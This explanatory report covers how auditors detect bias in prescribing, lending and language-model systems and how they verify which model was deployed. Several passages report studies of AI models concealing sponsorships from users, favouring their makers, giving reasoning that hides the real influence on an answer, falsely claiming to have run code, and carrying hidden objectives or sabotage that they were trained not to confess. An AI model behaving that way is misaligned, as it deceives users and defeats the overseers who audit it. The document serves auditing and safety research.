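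Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann took the findings to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On 18 February 2025 the Institute ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had engaged in indirect discrimination. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains this as a seemingly neutral practice that disproportionately affects one gender. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Institute held that the test had created a presumption of discrimination and that Meta had failed to refute it. It also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its system for stereotyping and correct it.

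The Institute did not have to establish why the adverts reached different people. MediaLaws notes that the system learns from users' clicks, so past behaviour is one possible cause. Meta acknowledged that the system can also use gender, according to Dotto, in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The complainants did not have to work out which factor mattered, or whether anyone at Meta had intended the result. Once the presumption was in place, Meta, which had the data and the code, had to offer a better explanation.

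France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, in Human Resources Director, quotes its finding that the system treats users "differently because of their gender". NDTV reports that the watchdog recommended changes and gave Meta three months to report on them, and that Meta said it disagreed. Neither this decision nor the Dutch ruling is legally binding, though experts told Dotto that a court would have to consider the Dutch ruling if the case went further.

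### When a test finds nothing

A paired query can miss a skew that depends on a proxy. If the prescribing software ignores the insurance field but reacts to postcodes, and privately insured patients live in different areas from other patients, switching the insurance field will have no effect, but a comparison of real patients would still show a gap. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* looks for bias through proxies instead of relying on an explicit label. An auditor should ideally run queries that change the explicit label and queries that change its proxies, then compare real groups. If only the real groups differ, the cause may be an input the auditor never changed or a difference in the patients' medical needs.

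Changing more of the record can produce unrealistic patients. If the software receives the record of a man with a past pregnancy, or of a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job, its answer may reveal little about its advice for real patients. Even a plausible change can look artificial, since doctors rarely write in their notes that a patient has a high income. The auditor can ask clinicians to pick out the records they find unconvincing, then check whether the result holds without those records.

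The developer may also update the system during the test. If the auditor ran all the privately insured versions first and the publicly insured versions a week later, an update in between could be mistaken for a gap between the two or hide a real one. Running the queries in random order spreads the effect of an update over both versions. The auditor can also resubmit a fixed set of cases at the beginning, middle and end of the test to see whether the answers have changed.

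Suppose none of this went wrong, and the auditor ran 280 pairs. In 14 of them the software recommended drug A only for the privately insured version, and in 11 only for the publicly insured version. The gap is about 1 percentage point and is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.4 to 4.6 points. The software could still favour privately insured patients by 4 points, which would affect thousands of people at a large hospital chain, so it would be wrong to report that insurance makes no difference.

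The auditor can reasonably report that, among patients like those in the test, this version of the software probably does not favour privately insured patients by 5 points or more. With the same rate of disagreement, the auditor would need more than 860 pairs to rule out a gap of 2 points in either direction, even if the disagreements split evenly.

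## Tracing a skew back to its cause

Suppose an auditor has shown that the prescribing software recommends drug A to 600 patients where the guideline supports 500. The extra 100 could come from any of the six points where people make choices, from the target label to an adjustment after the model has run. Starting at the end, with the threshold and any later adjustment, usually saves time because these are written rules. If they do not explain the extra 100, the auditor has to experiment on the function or the data behind it.

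| Method | What the auditor needs | What a positive result points to |
|---|---|---|
| Switch one input in matched cases | Permission to run queries | An input that the function responds to |
| Retrain without a suspect | Training data, code, computing power | The input, data source or label that the auditor removed |
| Compare readable models of scores and outcomes | Past cases with inputs, scores and outcomes | An input that counts for more than outcomes support |
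| Search for an equally accurate model with less disparity | Training data and group records | The choice among candidate models |

### Switching inputs

Paired queries can narrow down the cause of a gap as well as measure it. The auditor takes the 100 patients who got drug A against the guideline, sets one input to a neutral value in every record, and counts how many recommendations change. The auditor then restores that input and repeats the test with the next one. If changing the insurer alters 62 of the 100 recommendations and no other input alters more than 5, the insurer field deserves a closer look.

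Changing one input at a time fails to reveal the cause when either of two inputs is enough to produce the skew. Suppose the function favours A if the patient has private insurance or lives in a wealthy postcode, and most of the 100 patients meet both conditions. Changing either input alone has almost no effect, so the auditor might wrongly rule out both. Changing them together would reveal their influence, but a system with 20 inputs has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so the auditor needs some idea of which combinations to try.

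A language model receives free text, which has no fields to switch. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated the search for possible causes in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). Their program looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers, then has an AI agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measure how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Google's Gemma misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", although it did not use them as a maximum and minimum. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers. A full investigation costs a dollar or two.

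Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects and treat the agent's written explanations as possibly wrong. They also limit their claims to behaviour. The experiment shows that the parameter names misled Gemma, but not what in its training made it rely on them.

### Retraining without the suspect

To test whether an earlier choice caused the skew, the auditor can rebuild the system without the suspected input, data source or label and see whether the skew disappears. Equally accurate models can differ by chance, so the auditor should first retrain several times without changing anything to see how much the results vary, then several times with the change. If five unchanged runs recommend drug A to between 588 and 611 patients, and five runs without data from the heavily marketed clinics recommend it to between 507 and 529, those clinics are probably the source.

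Removing a data source also leaves less data, which can change the recommendations by itself. The auditor can check for this by removing the same number of randomly chosen records instead.

Removing an input is the least reliable version of the test, because the model can learn the same bias from proxies. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) points out that removing race from a credit score can even make the bias harder to find, because the bias is then spread across many inputs. So if the skew stays the same after an input is removed, that does not show that the information in the input was irrelevant.

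### Comparing a score with what happened

An auditor who cannot query or retrain a system may still be able to get records of past cases, for instance through a public records request. Tan and colleagues designed a method for this situation.

Suppose a hospital's software scores patients' risk of an emergency admission in the coming year and recommends a paid home-monitoring service to those with high scores. For 20,000 past patients, the auditor has the inputs, the scores and a record of who was later admitted. The comparison takes four steps:

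1. Put scores and outcomes on the same scale. Here, each extra point multiplies the odds of admission by about 2.7 (one unit of log-odds).
2. Fit a readable model to the scores. Tan and colleagues use a sum of separate curves, one for each input, with extra terms for pairs of inputs if needed. Anyone can read off how many points each value of an input adds.
3. Fit the same type of model to the actual admissions, using the same patients and inputs.
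4. Subtract one set of curves from the other.

Using the same type of model makes the last step possible, since there is no obvious way to subtract one neural network from another. For input *i* with value *x*, the gap is

$$\text{gap}_i(x) = h_i^{\text{score}}(x) - h_i^{\text{outcome}}(x)$$

Compared with no earlier hospital visits, five add 2.0 points in the model of the scores but 0.8 in the model of admissions, a gap of 1.2. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 5%, five visits in effect raise the software's estimate to 28%, while the estimate based on admissions rises to about 10%.

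The auditor should check that the gap is not just noise. If the two estimates have standard errors of 0.1 and 0.2 and a covariance of 0.005, the standard error of the gap is √(0.01 + 0.04 − 0.01), or 0.2. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.8 to 1.6.

A gap of 1.2 suggests that the software gives earlier visits more weight than they deserve as a sign of future admissions. The developer may have trained it to predict spending, which rises with every visit. Somebody may also have raised the weight deliberately because frequent visitors are more likely to buy the service. But several innocent explanations remain:

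| Innocent explanation | How the auditor can check it |
|---|---|
| Few patients had five visits, so the software had little data to learn from | Count them, in the developer's training data if possible |
| The software adds a flat 0.4 points per visit, but the real risk levels off | See whether the gap is small at one visit and grows steadily |
| The software uses something the auditor lacks, such as the reason for each visit | Test whether both readable models are wrong about the same patients |
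| The developer used data from hospitals where frequent visitors were sicker | Repeat the comparison with those hospitals' records |
| Frequent visitors got extra care, which prevented admissions | Compare them with similar patients who did not get it |

The check for missing inputs works because, if the data lack an input that affects both the scores and the outcomes, both models will tend to make errors on the same people. Tan and colleagues tried it on four scoring systems and found that the two models' errors were essentially uncorrelated for three of them. For COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13, which suggests that the public data lacked something the software used.

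They also tried the method on systems whose contents they partly knew. It recovered the exact weights (3, 1 and 1) of a simple rule for police stops. For a Chicago police score, it gave no weight to the eight inputs the police said they did not use, including race and sex. The COMPAS results are less certain. The score appeared to rate African Americans as riskier, and white people as less risky, than later outcomes supported. However, even the best readable model was off from the actual scores by about 2 points on a 10-point scale, and more complex models did no better. The outcomes themselves may also reflect discrimination. The finding about race is a good reason to ask for the missing inputs, but it is too weak to establish a cause.

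### Searching for a fairer model that is just as accurate

Sometimes a skew arises because the developer kept one model when another that was accurate enough would have had a smaller disparity. To find out, the auditor trains many candidates on the same data and label, varying the settings, inputs and random starting numbers. They discard any below an agreed level of accuracy and measure the disparity of the rest.

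Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of group X and 48% of group Y, a gap of 12 percentage points. If some of 200 candidate models are equally accurate but have gaps of about 5 points, the lender could have had a smaller gap with the same label and data. If every accurate candidate has a gap between 11 and 13 points, the label or the data is more likely the cause.

The best candidate will probably look better than it is. Suppose all 200 candidates have a true gap of 12 points, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The smallest measured gap would be about 9 points. The auditor should therefore test the winner on fresh cases. The search also does not test whether the label is right, so it could find a fairer way to predict costs without anyone noticing that cost was the wrong target.

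In the United States, the search for a less discriminatory alternative can decide a discrimination case. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that once a firm has justified a practice that disadvantages a group, the claimant can respond with an alternative that serves the firm's goals equally well with less disparity. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, claimants were poorly positioned to find out whether such an alternative existed, and firms had little incentive to look.

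It is unsettled how closely an alternative must match the original system's effectiveness. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that courts and regulators have asked for "equally effective" or "approximately equally effective" alternatives. The US housing department rejected both "equally effective" and "at least as effective" as requirements, and asked only that the alternative be supported by evidence and not be speculative. An auditor should agree on the permitted loss of accuracy before starting the search, because allowing a loss of two percentage points instead of half a point can reverse the answer.

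### A sponsor's instruction or a learned preference

When a language model gives advice, a skew can also come from the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that deployers usually put in front of every conversation. A shopping assistant may favour a product because of an instruction in the system prompt or a preference learned in training.

Companies' public documents describe fairly cautious arrangements. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) surveyed these documents in May 2026 and found mostly clearly labelled adverts such as those that may appear below ChatGPT's answers for some users. It found no documented system with an open auction for places inside the generated text.

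Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what could happen if a company used the system prompt to promote sponsors. They asked 23 models to recommend one of two flights. The system prompt encouraged but did not require the models to favour sponsoring airlines, whose flights cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. In another test, the user asked to book a non-sponsored flight. Models that brought up a sponsored alternative concealed the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average.

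Wu and colleagues picked the sponsored airlines at random for each trial, so an existing preference for some airlines cannot explain the results. The instruction caused the skew, but the size of the skew depended on the model. Changing the instruction did not always help. Two GPT models often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when the researchers told them to consider only the customer's interests.

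*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments with twelve models and found that a user could remove the effect in all of them by briefly asking for a table, except when the sponsored product was harmful. An auditor who asks for a table comparing all the options may therefore get fair answers from an assistant that steers users who don't ask for one.

One test is to run the same model with and without the deployer's instructions. Suppose an assistant chooses between pairs of identical products, and picks the one carrying the sponsor's name 70% of the time with the instructions and 55% without them. An unbiased assistant would pick it 50% of the time, so removing the instructions eliminates 15 of the 20 extra percentage points. The other 5 probably come from training.

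This subtraction can mislead if the instructions bring out something the model had already learned. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to match its own name or a rival's with a list of good and bad words. On the ChatGPT website, it favoured itself in 90% of its choices against Claude and 98% against Gemini. Through the API, which lacks the website's system prompt, it did so in 51% and 53%, no better than chance. Adding one line that told GPT-4o it was ChatGPT raised these figures to 91% and 94%. When the line gave a rival's name instead, GPT-4o favoured that rival almost every time.

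That line only gives the model a name, and the tendency to favour whatever carries that name came from training. Deleting the line would remove the skew, which might lead an auditor to blame the deployer by mistake. Lehr and colleagues' result also shows why auditors should test a product through the interface that its customers use.

Auditors can swap product names to test whether a system favours a product regardless of its quality. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents grade answers all written by one model but labelled with the names of different models. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT's. OpenAI's agent did the reverse in one of two datasets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's.

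### Following a preference through training

Retraining a large language model to test one suspicion is usually too expensive, but some developers publish copies saved after each stage of training. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) used these copies to trace brand preferences. Models tend to say Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. Across 102 models, the favourite changed between naming and recommending in 26 of 42 product categories.

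Parikh compared copies of three openly published models from successive training stages by asking each copy to choose from the same short lists. The stage that teaches a model to answer questions barely changed its choices. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. It raised the probability of choosing the recommended brand over the famous one by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points in the three models. Parikh then searched for relevant advice in 260,000 pairs used to train one model family, and found the recommended brand in only three of the better answers and one of the worse ones.

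An auditor who searched the training data for a sponsor's name would therefore have found almost nothing. Parikh suspects that the preferences came from other AI models that had judged which answers were better. In the one case with a single known judge, the student's choices moved 8 points towards the judge's own favourites. As far as anyone has shown, this is an embedded bias. The evidence on timing covers only three models with similar training, and for one of them the change appeared at a later stage when measured differently.

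The same study found a preference for in-house products, but only for AI assistants. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their recommendations for an AI assistant, while other companies' models named it in 15% of theirs. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did. A commercial motive would not obviously produce that pattern.

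A skew may also begin before the final choice. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, separate the needs a user states from the assumptions the model adds, and the list of candidates from the filtering and final choice. If a rival product never reaches the list, an auditor who studies only the final choice will miss the cause. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes how a skew can begin even earlier, in the questions the assistant asks, and tests this with simulated shoppers. An assistant steering shoppers toward a light laptop with a poor battery can ask how much weight matters, never mention battery life, and then recommend that laptop as the best fit for the answers. An auditor needs the whole conversation to notice this.

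### Looking for an objective that someone trained in

So far the auditor has known what the skew was, but a developer could train a preference into a model and train the model to hide it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues created a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded answers, and asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

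As Goyal and colleagues noted, the team that failed could only run queries, while a team that succeeded had the weights and training data. But only one team failed, so differences in skill or luck could also explain the result.

People who have learned the answer cannot play the game again, so later researchers replaced the teams with AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, analyze data and inspect its internals found the answer only 13% of the time under realistic conditions.

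Sheshadri and colleagues then built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including subtle self-promotion and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained the models not to confess, and gave an AI agent ten guesses at each model's hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another AI model write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside a conversation. Tools that read or altered the model's internals did less well overall, and one intended to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%.

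These results seem to conflict with those of the human teams, but none of the tools gave the agent the training data. How the researchers planted the behaviour also mattered a great deal. For the hardest group of models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than about 2 percentage points.

Some newer methods use training as a test. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for the soft drink Fanta in a small language model. Their method requires both the suspect model and the original it came from. The auditor freezes the original, attaches a small trainable component, and trains the component to imitate the suspect on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The component is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mainly picks up the most consistent one, and the combined model promotes Fanta much more openly than the suspect does. An auditing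 agent identified the preference in all 30 sessions with the combined model, compared with 33% of sessions with the suspect. The researchers had told the agent to look for preferences, but not which one. They had also planted the preference in a way that suited their detection method.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, instead train a model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, while allowing only a small share of its trainable numbers to change. A model that already has the behaviour learns it faster than one that does not. One version of Alibaba's Qwen was known to claim falsely that it had run computer code. With 5% of its numbers free to change, it showed this behaviour at 64% of the level reached with full training, compared with 0% for two behaviours that an extensive search had not found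 in it. An auditor looking for a sponsor's influence would have to guess the sponsor, but not the questions that trigger the preference. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

Anthropic has tested its procedure for auditing models before release. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) reports that a person working with an AI agent identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The team had not trained the saboteurs to conceal themselves, so finding them was easier than finding the objective in the 2025 experiment.

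The researchers in all these experiments knew who had planted the behaviour and why, but an auditor who found a preference for Fanta in a commercial model would not. Fanta's maker might have paid for it, or the model might have picked it up the way Parikh's models came to recommend Brooks.

### What an explanation is worth as evidence

Developers often answer questions about a recommendation with a feature attribution, which divides a score among the inputs. A common type starts from the average score over all patients and lists how far each input moved this patient's score up or down. Take a patient for whom drug B is better by 1 point, and compare the software with and without a 3-point bonus for drug A:

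| | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for A | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Kidney function | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Age | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Score for this patient | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Recommendation | B | A |

The bonus reverses the recommendation but doesn't change the contributions of kidney function and age. The whole bonus is in the starting average, which a doctor reading the explanation may never see. An auditor should therefore ask for that average and compare it with what the guideline implies.

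Even a complete attribution describes the function, not its designer's reasons. The sponsor's bonus, the profit margin in the label and the doctors' prescribing habits all led to the same function, so any attribution that depends only on how outputs respond to inputs will be identical for all three.

Tools that read a model's internal activations may not reveal causes either. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. Three such tools did not improve its predictions, though all three had helped in earlier audits of specially trained models. The tools' output often mentioned both the edited detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. One tool's output stated the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

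Language models can also explain themselves, and many write out their reasoning before answering. Betley and colleagues tested how far to trust this. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. They swapped the two sides in half the trials. With *p* as the share of estimates on the good side, they defined

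$$\text{bias} = 2(p - 0.5)$$

The most biased models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 0.8, so around 90% of their estimates helped the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, which corresponds to 58%.

Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote that they were aiming for the good side, while Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the bet. In one example, where the good cause would win if the estimate stayed at or below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly writing that it would answer honestly. For most commercial models, the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning. They did obtain the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, which almost never acknowledged the influence.

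In a more realistic test, a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged its effect on the estimate. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues caution against ranking models by these results, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude.

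An auditor can still treat a stated reason as a prediction and test it. Suppose prescribing software recommends drug A, and the stated reason is that drug B might harm the patient's kidneys. The auditor can change the record to show healthy kidneys and resubmit it. If the software still recommends A, but the stated reason is now the patient's age, the first recommendation probably didn't depend on the kidneys.

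## Checking that the audited system is the one in use

An audit describes only the copy of a system that the auditor tested. Suppose an auditor finds that version 4.2 of the prescribing software recommends drug A no more often than the guideline supports. Patients benefit from this finding only if their clinics run version 4.2 with the settings the auditor tested. A month later, the developer may retrain the function on new prescriptions and install version 4.3, and the doctors' screens will look the same. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) therefore proposes giving the auditor a description of the kinds of model the owner may switch to after the audit.

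The system's behaviour can also change while the version number stays the same. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists money-saving changes that customers of a language model cannot see: the provider may compress the weights, drop the start of a long conversation, use a cheaper set of hidden instructions or allow less reasoning. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a provider may also unintentionally serve a different model under the advertised name. Different customers may also get different versions, as when pymetrics trained a separate model for each employer. Companies usually know about a regulator's audit or can easily detect it, as *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) points out, so they could treat auditors differently from everyone else.

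Language models' answers also vary at random. Most models pick each word by a weighted draw, and even with the draw switched off, rounding can change the answer. A computer that kept only three significant digits would add 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right and get 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,010. Graphics chips change the order of their additions depending on how many requests they are handling. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that one changed word then changes every later word.

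This variation makes it hard to detect a substitute from its answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) studies providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model, which nobody can detect from a single response. Honest providers also differ in their settings, so a test has to allow for those differences. With 200 requests, other tests that allowed for the same range of settings had no power to detect substitution in 10% of requests.

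The remedies below run roughly from cheap to expensive.

| Remedy | What it proves | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Version record | The company has stated which version ran and when | Whether the statement is true |
| Replay of 300 random cases | Probably fewer than 1% of logged answers came from something else | Whether the log is complete and genuine |
| Commitment | The company fixed one particular file on a known date | Whether that file produced anyone's advice |
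| Zero-knowledge proof of an output | The committed model gave this output for this input | What happened to the output afterwards |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fairness | The committed model meets one stated condition | Whether it was the right condition |
| Secure hardware | A genuine chip ran this program with these weights | Whether the chip and its maker deserve trust |

None of these methods shows that the objective was appropriate, the data were sound or the fairness measure was well chosen. The hospital software that predicted costs could have had a valid proof for every score and still disadvantaged Black patients. Kim (2017) made this objection early on in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, arguing that technical tools cannot prevent discrimination by themselves because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code.

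### Version records and change notices

A useful version record covers everything that can alter a recommendation: the weights, any code that adjusts the scores, the thresholds and, for a language model, the system prompt and sampling settings. It also lists which customers had each version and when. If a patient complains in November about advice from March, the overseer can ask for the version that produced it.

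In a change notice, the developer tells the overseer about an update, ideally before it takes effect. For written rules, the developer can mark the lines that changed. Retraining a learned function changes nearly every number in the file, even if the recommendations hardly change, so a list of those changes would be useless. The notice should instead include the old and new versions' recommendations for the same fixed set of test cases, and how many recommendations changed in each group of patients.

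Records are easy to keep and catch honest mistakes, such as a clinic missing an update. But they prove only what the company has stated. Signing them does not help much because the signer is the party under suspicion, as Song notes about signed receipts.

### Replaying logged cases

To check the record, an auditor can rerun real cases on the audited copy:

1. The deployer logs each case with its inputs, version, settings and output, plus the number that started any random draws.
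2. The deployer fixes the log, for instance by giving the overseer a fingerprint of it every night.
3. Only then does the auditor choose cases at random.
4. The auditor reruns them on the reference copy and compares the answers.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters, because a company that knew the sample in advance would have to get only those cases right. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses the same order, drawing random samples from records the operator has already committed to, which limits the work of checking. Godinot and colleagues apply a similar idea to live queries, requiring the provider to label a large set of cases without learning which ones the auditor will use.

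Suppose a different model produced a share *q* of the logged answers, and replay exposes every one of them. The chance that *n* random cases include none of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

If *q* is 1%, this comes to 299 cases, compared with 29 for a substitution affecting 10% of answers and 2,995 for one affecting 0.1%. The size of the log makes no difference as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 cases are enough whether the clinics logged 30,000 or 3 million. If different clinics might have different versions, the auditor should sample each one separately. Checking 50 clinics for a 10% substitution takes 29 cases at each, or 1,450 in all.

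Three hundred cases are too few if the substitute often gives the same advice as the audited model. If the two agree on 80% of patients, only 0.2% of the log will show a mismatch, and the auditor will need about 1,500 cases. Comparing scores instead of recommendations avoids most of this increase, since two different functions rarely produce identical scores.

Random variation is a bigger problem. If 2% of the audited system's own answers change on a rerun, a single mismatch doesn't prove that a different system is in use. The auditor has to distinguish a mismatch rate of 2% from one of about 3%, which takes around 2,700 cases for a 95% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm, so it is worth making the reruns exact. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that the chips' apparent randomness comes from rounding decisions that software can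 predict and reproduce by simulating the original chip.

An auditor with the reference copy can replay the log and catch substituted answers that nobody could detect from yes-or-no predictions alone. But replay covers only what is in the log, so the auditor should also collect some answers from patients or doctors and check that the log contains them. Replay also requires the weights and people's records, which a developer may show to an auditor but not to the public.

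### Fixing a model without revealing it

A commitment is a published fingerprint that fixes a model without revealing it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed using commitments to hold automated decisions to account. One of its examples is choosing which taxpayers to audit, where publishing the rule would help people evade it. A summary of the work, also called *Accountable Algorithms*, describes a protocol that produces evidence that overseers can examine after a decision, even if all or part of the decision policy stays secret.

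For the prescribing software, a simple commitment works like this:

1. The developer puts everything that determines a recommendation into one file, *M*.
2. It draws a long random number, *r*, and keeps it secret.
3. It runs both through a hash function *H*, which turns a file of any size into a short string (64 characters for one common type), and publishes the result with the date:

$$c = H(r, M)$$

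4. The auditor receives *M* and *r* in confidence, computes the string and compares it with *c*. If the two match, the auditor tests *M*.
5. In a later dispute, a court can demand *M* and *r* and repeat the comparison.

The commitment is binding because nobody knows how to find two different files with the same string. Changing one weight out of 21 million produces a completely different *c*. The commitment is also hiding, meaning that nobody can learn anything useful about *M* from *c*. The developer needs *r* for this second property. If the system were a simple scorecard with three whole-number weights between 0 and 100, there would be only 1,030,301 possible scorecards, and without *r* a competitor could hash them all within seconds and see which one matched.

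If the file the developer commits to contains only the model's weights, the developer could still add a bonus for a sponsor in separate code the day after the audit. Even committing to all the code does not show which parts of it run. The code X released, for example, included parts that its feed never called.

### Proving that a committed model gave the answer

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. It can connect a commitment to a particular piece of advice. For a patient's record *x* and a recommendation *y*, the developer proves that

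$$\text{it knows } M \text{ and } r \text{ such that } H(r, M) = c \text{ and } M(x) = y$$

Roughly speaking, the developer writes every step of the calculation as an equation and combines the equations into polynomials, which the checker tests at random points instead of repeating the calculation. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so if *d* is a million and there are 10²⁴ possible points, a false polynomial passes one test with a probability of at most one in 10¹⁸. Extra random numbers mask the values the checker sees.

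Proofs of this kind have recently become possible for large language models. The baseline is an older system, zkLLM, which *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured on a version of Llama 2. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and Solberg released Sable the same month. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main figures for FlashProve.

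| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, about 17 billion of them active per token |
| Proving speed | 388 seconds per run | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 110 tokens a second |
| Size of proof | 183 kB | 135 MiB | 18.8 MB |
| Time to check | 2.4 seconds | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the model, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Before the first proof, it also takes 39 minutes to compute a commitment to the weights, which then covers about 16 million requests. That commitment is fast by recent standards. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about training, needed 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, which would come to 14 to 16 hours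 for a model the size of FlashProve's.

The two new systems, FlashProve and Sable, prove different things. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default proves only that one token was the model's top choice after the preceding text, and does not check random draws. Sable proves the whole reply, including the draws and the decision to stop. But unlike FlashProve, which hides the weights, Sable is not zero-knowledge, and a company that used it on secret weights would leak them after about 20,000 proofs.

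The proofs need exact whole numbers, so both systems also convert the model into an integer version and prove that answers came from that version, not the original. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard benchmarks, but similar accuracy does not guarantee a similar skew. The auditor would therefore have to test the integer version, and the deployer would have to serve that version to patients.

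Song's system avoids the conversion by checking a random sample of the ordinary model's calculations, within a tolerance for rounding. It has produced a full proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights in 450 seconds. With the default settings, an accepted proof means only that less than half of the computation was out of tolerance and fewer than half of the tokens broke the rule for random draws. Stricter limits require more samples. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also uses sampling. Its method commits to a whole run of the 7-billion-weight model in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce a full proof.

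The software that checks the proofs may also contain errors. Anthropic's collaborators proved FlashProve's protocol correct in Lean, a proof-checking language, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

### Proving that a committed model is fair

The same method can prove a property of the model itself. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, built an early system of this type for a lender that wants to keep its model secret. The lender commits to its weights before it takes any applications. Each applicant then gets a decision, a number *ε*, and a proof that both came from the committed model. With *x*\* for the applicant's record and *z* for all inputs except protected ones such as gender, *ε* means that

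$$f(x) = f(x^*) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \lVert z - z^* \rVert \leq \varepsilon$$

In other words, anyone whose other details are within a distance *ε* of the applicant's would get the same decision, whatever their gender. A larger *ε* is better for the applicant. Applicants all check against the same commitment, so they also learn that the lender used one model for all of them. On a German credit dataset, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average and was 43.5 kB in size. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of two to eight units.

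Like a paired query, the condition can miss proxies. A lender that rejected everyone in a mostly minority postcode could still give applicants acceptable-looking certificates.

A proof about group approval rates would cover this case. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on the difference between two groups' approval rates, calculated from the model's weights and a few population statistics, such as how far average incomes differ between the groups. Because the method doesn't have to prove individual decisions, it could handle a network with 47 million weights in 343 seconds. The paper puts the largest network FairProof can handle at 130 weights. *FairZK*'s result depends on the population statistics, which may describe a particular bank's applicants badly even if they are accurate for the country.

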